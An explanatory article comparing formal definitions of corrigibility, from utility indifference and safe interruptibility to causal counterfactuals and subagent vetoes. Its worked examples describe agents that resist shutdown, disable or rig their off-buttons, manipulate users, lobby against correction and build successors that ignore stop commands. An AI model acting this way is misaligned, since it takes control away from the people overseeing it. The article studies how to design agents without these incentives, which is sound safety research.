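# Mathematical definitions of corrigibility and how they compare

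## What a formal definition of corrigibility has to capture

An AI system is corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it correct it, change its goals or shut it down, and does not work against them while they try. The term came into AI research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), a short notice from October of that year, introduced it as the name of a new problem area, and the full treatment appeared at a workshop the following January. An exact definition matters because the informal idea leaves room for disagreement about particular systems. For example, people could disagree about whether a chatbot is obedient if it closes when its user says stop but first talks most users out of saying it.

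### The informal criteria of 2015

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave four conditions as a minimum:

1. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers of the breakage.
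4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems. Any new agent it creates must therefore be corrigible too.

Several of these words are hard to formalize. "Attempt" refers to what the system is trying to do, which its behaviour may not reveal. "Tends to repair" does not specify how much time and effort the system should spend. Soares and colleagues noted that an agent should not preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", since it could then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

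Their formal work covers only shutdown, which they regarded as a brute form of correction, and an agent that maximises a utility function U (a function that scores outcomes). They listed five requirements. U must give the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, no incentive to prevent the press, and no incentive to cause it. U must favour building successor agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should maximise the programmers' ordinary utility function, which is their first and possibly flawed attempt to write down their goals. This last requirement, which has no counterpart among the informal criteria, excludes a machine that is easy to correct only because it does nothing.

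The two lists are easy to confuse. Nayebi (2026), for instance, paraphrases the five requirements as a definition of corrigibility, although Soares and colleagues offered them as the minimum that a solution to one small problem must achieve. Not everyone accepts all five, either. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, quotes a shorter list by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which requires that the agent neither prevent the button from being pressed nor cause it to be pressed. Thorstad drops the ban on causing it, arguing that an agent may rightly encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. The argument for keeping the ban is that an agent that wants the button pressed strongly enough might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press it.

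### Why a maximiser may resist shutdown

Suppose that an agent gets utility 10 if it finishes its task and 0 if it is shut down first, that its programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.3, and that disabling the button reduces the agent's utility by 1. Leaving the button alone gives an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, and disabling it gives 10 − 1 = 9, so an agent that maximises expected utility disables the button. It does so because the task goes better if it keeps running, without any fear of death or hostility. The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. Suppose an agent that maximises U learns that its programmers meant to give it a different function, U*. It will usually rate the switch to U* poorly because it rates everything by U, so it has a reason to prevent the switch or to hide that one is needed.

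How often real agents would be in this position is disputed. Thorstad points out that an agent may have many goals, possibly including a respect for human preferences that outweighs the gain from staying on. Concluding that an agent will resist shutdown because shutdown hinders one of its goals therefore requires further assumptions about what else it values and how much. This objection affects how worried people should be, but it matters much less for defining corrigibility, because a definition has to distinguish agents that resist from agents that do not, however common each kind is.

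Soares and colleagues rejected an obvious remedy, which is to subtract utility when the agent deceives its programmers, blocks the button and so on. An agent that would still gain from misleading its programmers has an incentive to look for ways of influencing their beliefs that fall outside the penalty's definition of "deception". Soares and colleagues wanted an agent without that incentive, which is one reason their formal requirements concern incentives rather than conduct.

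### Policies, causal graphs and interventions

Most of the later definitions use a small stock of concepts from decision theory and causal modelling.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action for everything it may have observed. For example, "close the chat if the user says stop, otherwise reply" is a policy. The expected utility of a policy, E^π[U], is the average of U over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A bet with equal chances of winning or losing 1 has expected utility 0.

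A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the content-recommendation example in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), the posts an algorithm shows directly affect the user's opinion, and both the posts and the opinion directly affect the user's clicks. Each variable also has an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and some random noise. A causal influence model is a model of this kind in which some variables are an agent's decisions and some are utilities. The decision variables have no equations until the agent adopts a policy, which supplies them.

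Observing that X = x leaves every equation in place and restricts attention to the cases where X equals x. An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and keeps the rest, so X no longer depends on its usual causes but still has its usual effects. For example, seeing that a user received political posts is evidence about whatever led the algorithm to choose them. Assigning those posts by hand affects the user's opinion in the same way but provides no such evidence. A subscript marks the result of an intervention, so U_{S=0} is the utility that would follow if something outside the model set S to 0.

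### The shutdown problem as a common model

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, used these tools to build a model in which one can compare different definitions. The agent first makes a decision D1. The human then gives an instruction H, where H=0 is a request to shut down. The agent makes a second decision, D2, which is its decision whether to obey. The variable S records whether the system has shut down, with S=0 meaning that it has, and U is the human's utility. A shutdown problem is any causal influence model with one agent and two decisions that contains the path

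D1 ⇢ H ⇢ D2 ⇢ S ⇢ U,

where a dashed arrow stands for a chain of causes that may pass through other variables. The first link is where manipulation can enter, because what the agent does early on can change what the human later asks for.

An agent that decides to stop normally does stop, but Carey and Everitt give two reasons for separating the decision (D2) from shutdown itself (S). First, the agent may have used D1 to create other agents that do not take orders. S=0 requires that the system and all its subagents are off, so the agent's own decision to obey would no longer bring about shutdown. Second, the human's command may cut the power directly, in which case S=0 follows whatever the agent chose at D2. A model that treated the decision and the event as one variable could represent neither case, and the fourth informal criterion is about the first.

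The earlier model of Soares and colleagues also has three steps: an action, an observation that shows whether someone has pressed the button, and a second action. In its simplest version, shutting down is a kind of second action. When they turned to agents that can build successors, they had to let the utility function for shutdown depend on the first action too. Their model has no variable for the human's own utility, only the functions that programmers write for the agent. Carey and Everitt add that variable and place no restriction on how the human arrives at H, so the human in a shutdown problem may be attentive, careless or confused.

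The model covers a single shutdown request, which the human either makes or doesn't. For a longer interaction, Carey and Everitt suggest a separate shutdown problem for each moment, with D2 as the decision at that moment and D1 as all the decisions before it. They set zero utility at a level that is neutral for the human, and call a policy π beneficial if E^π[U] ≥ 0.

The model's variable S presupposes a definition of shutdown. Shutdown is simple for a program on a single computer, but Soares and colleagues asked what it should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building. If the agent immediately gives up control of its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first dismantles what it has built, parts of it must stay active for hours or days.

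### The chatbot example

Carey and Everitt's running example is a highly competent future chatbot whose training rewards it for the time that a person spends talking to it. Some people value the conversation and some do not. The chatbot can steer the talk so as to change whether the user asks it to stop, and it can ignore the request, for example by opening a new chat window. Carey and Everitt reduce this to six variables:

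- L, the user's latent values: l = 1 if the user values the conversation and l = 0 if not, each with probability 1/2.
- M, the first decision (D1): m = 1 if the chatbot manipulates the user and m = 0 if it does not.
- H, the request: h = m ⊕ l, where ⊕ is "exclusive or". Without manipulation h equals l, so the user asks for shutdown exactly when the conversation is unwelcome. With manipulation the request flips.
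- O, the second decision (D2): o = 0 if the chatbot decides to shut down and o = 1 if it decides to continue.
- S, the shutdown event: s = o, so in this example the chatbot's decision always takes effect.
- U, the user's utility: u = s(2l − 1). A conversation that continues is worth 1 to a user who values it and −1 to one who does not, and shutdown is worth 0 to both.

Under the policy "do not manipulate, then obey", m = 0 and o = h. If l = 1, then h = 1, the conversation continues and u = 1. If l = 0, then h = 0, the chatbot shuts down and u = 0. The expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 1/2, the value Carey and Everitt state. The same equations give the values for other policies.

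| Policy | u if l = 0 | u if l = 1 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not manipulate, then obey | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Manipulate, then obey | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Manipulate, then do the opposite of the request | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Do not manipulate, then continue regardless | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Do not manipulate, then shut down regardless | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Expected utility is not enough to define corrigibility. The chatbot that manipulates its user into flipping the request and then does the opposite of what the user asks has the same expected utility as the one that does neither, because the two reversals cancel out. The chatbot that ignores its user has expected utility 0, so it counts as beneficial. Obedience is not enough either, because the second policy in the table follows every instruction and is the worst of the five.

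The example also shows how much can depend on the choice between observation and intervention. Suppose the agent follows the policy "do not manipulate, then obey" and the user does not ask for shutdown (H=1). If the agent observes H=1, the user must value the conversation, so the expected utility is 1. Under do(H=1), the conversation also continues, but the instruction no longer reflects what the user wants. The two kinds of user remain equally likely, so the expected utility is 0. An agent that plans using the observational value will treat the absence of a request as evidence that the user values the conversation. This causes a problem for utility indifference, the oldest formal proposal.

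### Four questions for every definition

The proposals since 2010 differ in so many details that a fixed set of questions helps in comparing them.

1. What is corrigibility a property of? It may belong to a utility function, to a set of preferences, to a policy, or to an agent and a human together. Carey and Everitt define their version, shutdown instructability, by the policy and its consequences, so that a tester needs no access to the agent's internals and no assumption that it maximises anything. They concede that this leaves out intent, which the informal criterion against attempted manipulation includes. Their version also holds only relative to a particular human, so a policy could pass with an attentive user and fail with a distracted one.

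2. Which counterfactual does the definition use? Some definitions condition on the request and others intervene on it. Others again consider what would have happened if the human had wanted something different.

3. Does it need the human's true values? The reason for wanting a correctable system is that its designers have probably got its goals wrong. If they had the true U, they could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need to give instructions. A definition that mentions U can still serve as a standard that approximate methods should meet, but nobody can apply it directly as a design.

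4. What does it guarantee, and under which assumptions? A proof may establish only that the agent gains nothing by interfering with the request. That is compatible with a bad outcome for the human, who may be badly informed when the time comes to decide. Stronger results promise non-negative expected utility, or that the human would keep control after a change of mind, and they generally have to assume more about the human or the agent.

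## Indifference to the shutdown request

The oldest formal approach defines corrigibility as the lack of any incentive to change the chance of a shutdown request. An agent that gains nothing by changing that chance has no reason to spend effort blocking or provoking the request. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with the example of a person who sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against humanity. The detonator gives little protection by itself, because the AI could first take control of the explosives or the person. An AI indifferent to the explosion would have no reason to take that step, and its plan would be simpler and more likely to work without it.

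One way to make the AI indifferent is to set the utility of being destroyed equal to the utility of defecting successfully, but that requires knowing what defection is worth to the AI. Armstrong's method requires only access to the AI's utility function u. Let X be a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, which very probably sets off the explosives if X=1 and not if X=0. Group together all possible worlds that have the same history up to X. Within each group, let E₁ be the worlds where X=1 and E₀ the worlds where X=0, and write U(E₁) and U(E₀) for their average utilities, weighted by probability. The new utility function v agrees with u except in the worlds where X=1, where

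v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

The average of v over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀), which is also its average over E₀. Armstrong concluded that, until X happens, an agent maximising v makes the same decisions whatever the probability that X=1.

### The compensating term

Soares and colleagues applied this idea to the shutdown button. Here U_N is the programmers' ordinary utility function, U_S is a function that rewards shutting down, and U^A is the combined function that the agent maximises. The superscript distinguishes U^A from the human's utility U. The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Its effect depends on how large the rewards in U_S are compared with those in U_N.

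Suppose the task is worth 10 and shutdown 1, the programmers will press the button with probability 0.2, and disabling it reduces the task's value by 0.5. Leaving the button alone gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. Disabling it gives 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, so the agent disables it. If shutdown were worth c instead of 1, leaving the button alone would give 8 + 0.2c, and the agent would leave it alone once c exceeded 7.5. A very high c creates the opposite problem. Suppose the agent can raise the chance of a press to 0.6 by alarming its programmers, which also reduces the task's value by 0.5. That gives 0.4 × 9.5 + 0.6c, which is the better option once c exceeds 10.5. Between 7.5 and 10.5 the agent neither disables the button nor alarms its programmers, but this range narrows towards 10 as the loss from interfering shrinks. Soares and colleagues proved in general that the agent will accept a loss to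 prevent a press if c is low enough, and to cause one if c is high enough.

Programmers cannot simply choose the right c in advance. The LessWrong article *Utility indifference*, which shares its title with Armstrong's report, points out that they cannot foresee the best policies the AI will find and so cannot scale the two functions to match. The right value also changes over time. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery expects more from staying on, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. Soares and colleagues therefore added a correction, f, that depends on the agent's first action a₁:

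- U^A = U_N if nobody presses the button.
- U^A = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does.
- f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first term of f is the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from U_S. In the example, f = 10 − 1 = 9. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (1 + 9) = 10, and disabling it is still worth 9.5, so the agent leaves it alone.

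The same thing happens whatever the numbers. Let v_N(a₁) stand for E[U_N | no press; a₁]. Without a press the agent expects v_N(a₁). With a press it expects E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁), which is also v_N(a₁). If the probability of a press is p, the total is

(1 − p) v_N(a₁) + p v_N(a₁) = v_N(a₁),

and p drops out. The agent will not pay even a tiny cost, measured by v_N, to change p. Once somebody has pressed the button, f is a fixed amount that the second action cannot change, so the agent does whatever U_S rates highest and shuts down.

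### An agent that plans as if no request will come

Soares and colleagues proved that the compensated agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it believed that nobody would press the button. This follows from the calculation above, because a U_N-maximiser with that belief would maximise v_N. The compensated agent itself may predict the press accurately, but the prediction does not affect how it ranks its first actions.

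This behaviour helps make the agent useful, since the agent works on its task at full effort until the request arrives. It also gives the agent no reason to maintain the button. Suppose the button's wiring is wearing out, and repairing it would lower v_N from 10 to 9.9. The only benefit of the repair is that a press would reach the agent, and the agent places no value on that.

The agent also has no incentive to make its successors obey the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site and could, with a little extra work, make the machinery halt on command. Suppose this work lowers the task's value from 10 to 9.9, and U_S is 1 if the machinery halts after the button is pressed and −1000 if it keeps running. With software that obeys, f = 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, so the agent expects 1 + 8.9 = 9.9 if the programmers press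 the button. With software that ignores the command, f = 10 + 1000 = 1010, so the agent expects −1000 + 1010 = 10. It therefore writes the software that ignores the command. A harsher penalty in U_S would not change this choice, because f cancels the penalty in full.

Soares and colleagues generalised this into a theorem that the agent accepts any loss in U_S, however large, for any gain in v_N, however small. They traced the failure to a conflict between two of their own requirements. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser until the shutdown button is pressed cannot also make sacrifices to keep itself and its successors easy to shut down. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) presented another indifferent agent, one that learns its values from people. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's version avoids this failure but acts as if it had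 incorrect beliefs, and so may take bad gambles.

Indifference leaves other gaps. Carey and Everitt note that the agent has no incentive to ensure it receives the correct instruction, so it need not tell the human about a danger that would justify shutdown. It may also disable the button as a side effect. For example, if cutting power to the button's circuit sped up the task, doing so would raise v_N, so the agent would do it. Finally, because f uses conditional rather than causal expectations, the agent can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news.

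### Instrumental control incentives

Utility indifference is a method for building a utility function. Everitt and colleagues defined the missing incentive itself, for any causal influence model with a single decision D. (A shutdown problem has two decisions, but it fits the definition if the rule for the later one is held fixed.) Their definition uses a nested counterfactual, written U^A_{X_d} for a variable X and a possible decision d. This is the agent's utility if its actual decision stands but X takes the value that it would have had under d. In the content-recommendation example, it could be the number of clicks on the posts that the algorithm really shows, from a user whose opinions a different set of posts has shaped. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under its optimal policies and given its observations pa, some decision d makes

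E[U^A_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U^A | pa].

In the button example, the test takes the request H as X. Without compensation, the agent's best decision is to disable the button, which gives an expected utility of 9.5. If the agent still disabled the button and lost 0.5 utility for doing so, but the request arrived as often as it would with the button left alone, the expected utility would fall to 8.2 − 0.5 = 7.7. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on H. With compensation, the best decision is to leave the button alone, which gives an expected utility of 10. If the request then arrived as rarely as it would with the button disabled, the expected utility would still be 10, so the agent has no such incentive.

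The causal graph is often enough to rule out an instrumental control incentive. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves that a graph admits this incentive on X, meaning that at least one model with that graph has it, if and only if the graph contains a directed path D ⇢ X ⇢ U^A. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility. Designers can therefore check a proposed system before they know any of the probabilities. For example, a recommender whose reward depends on clicks may have an incentive to change its users' opinions, because a path runs from the posts through the opinions to the clicks.

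This graphical test cannot verify utility indifference. The compensated agent's utility still depends on whether somebody presses the button, so the path through H remains, and the incentive to interfere disappears only if f is exactly the right size. An error in f brings the incentive back, although it may be too weak to outweigh what the agent would lose by interfering.

The definition also does not require the agent to obey. An agent that ignores every request has no instrumental control incentive on H, because H does not affect what it achieves. The definition does not cover motives either. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes this kind of incentive, which concerns whether control over a variable would help or harm an optimal policy, from an intention, which concerns why the agent chose its policy.

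### Safe interruptibility

The agents described so far know the probabilities and use them to plan. Laurent Orseau, of Google DeepMind, and Armstrong studied agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Repeated interruptions might teach such an agent to avoid being interrupted. MIRI's notice of their work, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), gives the example of an agent that learns to disable its red button because it expects to be rewarded for the actions the button interrupts.

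"Safely Interruptible Agents" models an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy with another one, such as "go back indoors". When the conditions for interruption hold at time t, the replacement happens with probability θ_t. An agent is safely interruptible if the policy it learns still converges to one that would be optimal without interruptions, even on a schedule that lets θ_t rise towards 1.

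Whether a learner has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, both move this estimate towards a target that combines the reward r just received with the estimated value of the next state s′, discounted by a factor γ:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max_b Q(s′, b), the value of the best action available in s′.
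- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes in s′.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose that in state s′ continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 1, that an interruption forces the agent to stop with probability 0.2, and that there is no discounting. Q-learning values s′ at 10, because continuing is the best action there. Sarsa values it at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, because its average includes the forced stops. If disabling the button beforehand reduces the return by 0.5, Sarsa learns to disable it, because 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 is more than 8.2. Q-learning does not, because 9.5 is less than 10. The maximum in Q-learning's target removes the incentive to disable the button, as f does for a planning agent. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, in which a′ comes from the agent's own policy instead of the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong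 also showed that even ideal, uncomputable learners can be made safely interruptible in deterministic computable environments.

These results connect to learning algorithms that people already use, but they depend on how the interruption is modeled. If somebody lifts a robot off the floor after it has chosen to continue, the lost reward counts against continuing, and Q-learning too will learn to avoid the interruption. A safely interruptible agent also doesn't choose to obey, since the interruption overrides it. Like the compensated planner, it has no reason to keep the button working.

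### Holtman's six properties

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) tries to fix this last fault while keeping indifference. Its agent maximises the discounted sum of the rewards it receives at each step. The reward function is part of the simulated world, so accidents, other people or the agent itself can alter it. Like other maximisers, the agent normally has a reason to protect this function from change. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the utility function sits outside the world, where nothing can damage it. Holtman thinks this partly explains their finding that the agent does not preserve its shutdown behaviour.

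The running example is an agent in charge of a car factory. Before the button is pressed, each petrol car earns a reward of 2, and afterwards −2. An electric car always earns 1. People will press the button after six steps unless the agent diverts a tenth of its production into lobbying for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, the agent lobbied for a later press at every positive level of lobbying power that Holtman simulated. The correction, paid at the moment of the press, is

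f_c = V(R_N) − V(R_S),

where R_N and R_S are the reward functions for normal operation and for shutdown, and V is the total reward that an agent maximising each function could expect from that moment on. Both values start from the situation in which somebody has just pressed the button, so neither is conditional on whether a press occurs. With this correction the agent made petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones, without lobbying.

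The agent still planned as if no one would ever press the button. In one simulation, it upgraded its petrol line in the last step before the press and never used the upgrade. In another, it would not give up one car to stop a process that would destroy its ability to make electric cars, an ability it would need after the press. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 for any situation in which an agent maximising R_S could no longer reach a minimum reward, and with this penalty the simulated agent gave up the car.

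This led Holtman to add a sixth requirement to the five from 2015, that the agent should maintain whatever it needs for at least minimally successful shutdown. Holtman claims that the final agent meets all six under stated conditions, but the support for them varies. (Some other researchers dispute whether meeting them is enough to call an agent corrigible.)

| Requirement | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Shut down after a press | Formal proof |
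| 2. No incentive to prevent a press | Argument, plus design measures that make interference costly |
| 3. No incentive to cause a press | The same |
| 4. Build only successors that obey shutdown commands | Simulations and argument, plus a proof that the agent has an incentive to preserve R_S |
| 5. Otherwise maximise the normal function | Formal proof, with an exception for the added penalty |
| 6. Maintain the means of shutdown | Simulation, in worlds that are not hostile |

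The second and third requirements are fragile. In the simulations, the agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it would have reduced car production by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when doing so would have increased production by 1%. Holtman therefore recommends building the button so that tampering with it always uses up resources. The fourth requirement also has a gap, because R_S penalises finished petrol cars but not petrol engines. The agent therefore has no built-in reason to give an engine-making subagent a stop function. Holtman relies on the expectation that an advanced agent will have its own reasons to keep control of its subagents.

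The formal proofs assume that the agent can keep its reward function intact and that the rest of the world does not react to which reward function the agent has. Holtman tested what happens without these assumptions. When a character in the simulation offered extra petrol cars for deleting f_c, the agent refused four cars and accepted six. A large penalty for changing the reward function raised the number needed to just over 5,000. When the world could react to the agent's reward function, the agent built a device that would sabotage electric-car production if it detected R_S. The device never activates because the real agent has the combined function, but it lowers the calculated value of V(R_S) and so increases f_c. The agent then lobbied for an earlier button press to receive the larger f_c sooner. Holtman removed this incentive with a modified correction that does not need the second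 assumption.

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) replaced the stop button with an input terminal that lets people keep revising the agent's goals. Holtman claimed that the safety layer "partially, and sometimes fully" suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate those people. The paper also describes an agent that meets all six requirements and still lobbies, for reasons other than the compensation.

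## Conditional, causal and policy-level counterfactuals

Most definitions of corrigibility compare what happens if the human requests shutdown with what happens if the human does not. This "if" has three common readings, each of which produces a different agent. On the conditional reading, the agent averages over the cases in which no request comes. On the causal reading, it supposes that an outside intervention fixes the request, whatever the circumstances. On the policy-level reading, it works out what the human would have requested if the agent had followed some default policy.

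### Rigging the button

Suppose a task is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and the programmers decide whether to press the shutdown button for reasons unrelated to its value. If R is the value of the task, E[R | not pressed] is 5. Now suppose the agent attaches a device that holds the button up when the task is worth 10 and presses it when the task is worth 0. The button then stays unpressed exactly when the task is worth 10, so E[R | not pressed] rises to 10, although the task itself is no better.

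An agent that maximises this conditional value would give up almost 5 to install the device. The compensated agent of Soares and colleagues does maximise it, because it ranks its first actions by their value given no press. The programmers lose control of the button to the device, which presses it whenever the task fails. The compensating term then gives the agent as much utility as if the task had succeeded.

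The causal reading removes this incentive. The intervention do(not pressed) overrides the device and does not change the task, so E[R | do(not pressed)] is 5 with or without the device. If installing the device reduces the reward by 0.5, the value with the device is 4.5.

The agent has to value the task itself under the intervention, because using the intervention only in the compensating term can still leave an incentive to install the device. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* recalled an early formula that uses it only there. The formula gives the agent U_N + E[U_S | do(pressed)] if nobody presses the button, and U_S + E[U_N | do(not pressed)] if somebody does. With U_S set to 0 for simplicity, an agent without the device expects 5 whether or not anyone presses the button. With the device, it gets 10 in the half of cases without a press and 5 in the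 other half, an average of 7.5, so it still installs the device.

### Causal indifference

Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, described an agent that does so. Imagine a hidden mechanism that rolls a three-sided die. With a very small probability ε, the mechanism holds the button up however hard anyone pushes. With the same probability, it presses the button by itself. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent can see the button but not the die, and it receives utility only in the two rare cases: qU_N when the mechanism holds the button up and (1 − q)U_S when the mechanism presses it, where q is a number between 0 and 1. Apart from the constant factor ε, the agent maximises

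q E[U_N | do(H=1)] + (1 − q) E[U_S | do(H=0)].

Nothing anyone physically does affects the button in the two cases that count, so the agent gains nothing by pressing or guarding it. Carey and Everitt call this method causal indifference and add the two terms without weights.

Unlike the compensated agent, this one prepares for shutdown. In the building-site example with q = 1/2, software that halts the machinery on command scores ½ × 9.9 + ½ × 1 = 5.45, and software that ignores the command scores ½ × 10 − ½ × 1000 = −495. The agent writes the software that halts the machinery, because no compensating term cancels the penalty.

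This preparation can be excessive because the designers choose q. With q = 1/2, the agent gives shutdown as much weight as the task even if the real chance of a shutdown request is one in a thousand. Taylor expected such an agent to gather resources and put off important decisions until it had seen whether the button was pressed.

Whether the agent repairs the button's worn wiring depends on where the intervention acts. If do(H=0) sets the button itself, the agent has a reason to repair the wire, because the press still has to travel along it and an agent that never receives the press will score badly on U_S. If do(H=0) sets the signal that reaches the agent, the condition of the wire makes no difference.

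Taylor identified two problems, and both arise because the intervention separates the button from the wishes of the people who press it.

The first is that the agent accepts bad bets. Suppose the programmers want shutdown with probability 1/2 and press the button exactly when they want it. The agent is offered a bet that pays 2 if the programmers' wish and the button disagree and loses 1 if they agree. They always agree, so the bet is certain to lose 1. Under either intervention, however, the button is independent of the wish, so the two disagree with probability 1/2. If both of the agent's utility functions count the stakes, it expects to gain ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 and takes the bet.

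The second problem arises when people try to press the button, nothing happens, and they use bombs instead. The intervention do(H=1) keeps the button up but doesn't remove people's wish to press it, so the agent has to plan for these cases. Bombs would reduce U_N, so the agent has a reason to prevent people from using them, for example by psychological manipulation. Taylor was unsure whether any form of utility indifference could avoid both problems.

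A natural response is to intervene on people's wish to press the button instead of on the button itself. *Stop button: towards a causal solution*, another LessWrong article, does this by considering what would happen if people did or did not want to press it. One objection is that wishes normally have causes, such as seeing what the AI is doing. If the agent's utility depends only on wishes created by outside intervention, it can lock the doors to its button when people want to press it for ordinary reasons.

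### Path-specific objectives

Instead of fixing the request at a constant, an agent can give it the value that it would have had under some default action. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed this idea for what they call delicate state. This is any part of the world for which it is hard to write a reward and which deliberate influence can easily harm, such as people's political beliefs. Let Z be the delicate state, a the action under consideration and ā the default action. The agent maximises the expectation of

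U_{a, Z_ā},

which is its utility if it takes action a but Z turns out as it would have under ā. The test for an instrumental control incentive uses the same kind of nested counterfactual, and here it becomes the agent's objective.

In the earlier button example, an ordinary maximiser disables the button because that is worth 9.5 and leaving it alone is worth 8.2. Now let Z be the request and the default action be to leave the button alone. In the agent's calculation, disabling the button no longer makes the request less likely, so disabling it is worth only 7.7.

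Carey and Everitt treat causal indifference as a special case, because it also blocks the path from the agent's first decision to the request. But if Z includes both the programmers' wish and their request, keeping the default distribution leaves the two as closely matched as they would be under the default action. The agent then has no reason to take Taylor's bad bet or to plan for a button that mysteriously fails.

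An agent with no incentive to influence Z can still influence it. Like the compensated agent, this one will cut power to the button's circuit if doing so speeds up the task. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assume that the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They know of no way to prove that a system is stable. Their method also needs a causal model of the environment, because experiments alone cannot measure most path-specific effects over more than one step.

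Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) applies a similar idea to the agent's whole world model. The agent builds a model of a planning world that differs by design from the real one, finds the best action there, and performs that action in reality. For example, the planning world might keep the agent's current reward function no matter what people later type into the input terminal, so the agent would gain nothing by manipulating them.

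### Two subagents with vetoes

Taylor's formula adds two utilities, so a large enough gain in one can outweigh a loss in the other. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) avoids this by splitting the agent into two subagents. The first maximises E[U_N | do(not pressed), observations], and the second maximises E[U_S | do(pressed), observations]. If they don't both agree on an action, the AI takes a default action.

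Wentworth and Lorell expect each subagent to plan as if the button will certainly be settled in its favour, so both will agree that the winner should control everything afterwards. Until the button is settled, neither will accept an action that it rates below the default. For example, if the default is worth 0 to both, and the building-site software that ignores the shutdown command is worth 10 to the first subagent and −1000 to the second, the second will veto it. The obedient software can pass because it is worth 9.9 to the first and 1 to the second. Wentworth and Lorell also argue, with less confidence, that neither subagent will manipulate the button.

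One commenter objected to that last claim with an example that depends on how one reads "if". The example has three equally likely scenarios: somebody presses the button, nobody presses it, or the AI wins a lottery and gains control of the button. The utilities of the two subagents are 0 and 0 in each of the first two scenarios and 6 and −6 in the third. If they plan to leave the button unpressed after winning, the first subagent expects (0 + 6)/2 = 3 given no press, and the second expects 0 given a press. If they plan to press it instead, these values fall to 0 and −3, so both prefer to leave it unpressed. Under the interventions, however, each subagent averages over all three scenarios, which gives 2 and −2 under either plan. The commenter accepted that the objection had assumed the conditional reading.

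Other objections are harder to answer:

- The combined agent still makes bad bets about whether the button reflects people's wishes. Wentworth and Lorell suggested adding a third subagent that trades against the other two using the ordinary world model, but did not know whether it would bring back the incentive to influence the button.
- The second subagent may veto useful work. Suppose that investing costs 1 now and yields 10 at every later step, while the default yields 0 throughout. A subagent that is sure of shutdown after the first step may see only the cost. The reply was that U_S need not score an investment in the same way as U_N.
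- If the default is to do nothing and U_S already rates that as ideal, the second subagent will veto everything else.
- Neither subagent has a reason to keep the button working or to protect the people who might press it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the AI could kill its operators as a side effect.

### The request under a default policy

The third reading of "if" replaces the agent's entire course of action with a default one. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates it with a robot at a concert venue. The robot is meant to give wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband. A human checks only one person in a hundred, so the robot does best by giving everybody a wristband, which earns it an average of 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50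 for judging honestly.

Their remedy, the policy counterfactual, replaces the event X, "this person has a wristband", with the event Y, "this person would have a wristband if the robot had always checked ID". If π₀ is the default policy and h is everything the robot has observed, the probability of Y is

I_Y(h) = Σ_s P(s | h) P(X | s, π₀),

where s ranges over the possible starting conditions. The robot's own handing out of wristbands cannot change whether a person is an adult, so it no longer affects which drinks earn a reward. The robot doesn't have to follow the default policy, which would cost it a penalty for every ID check. It gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

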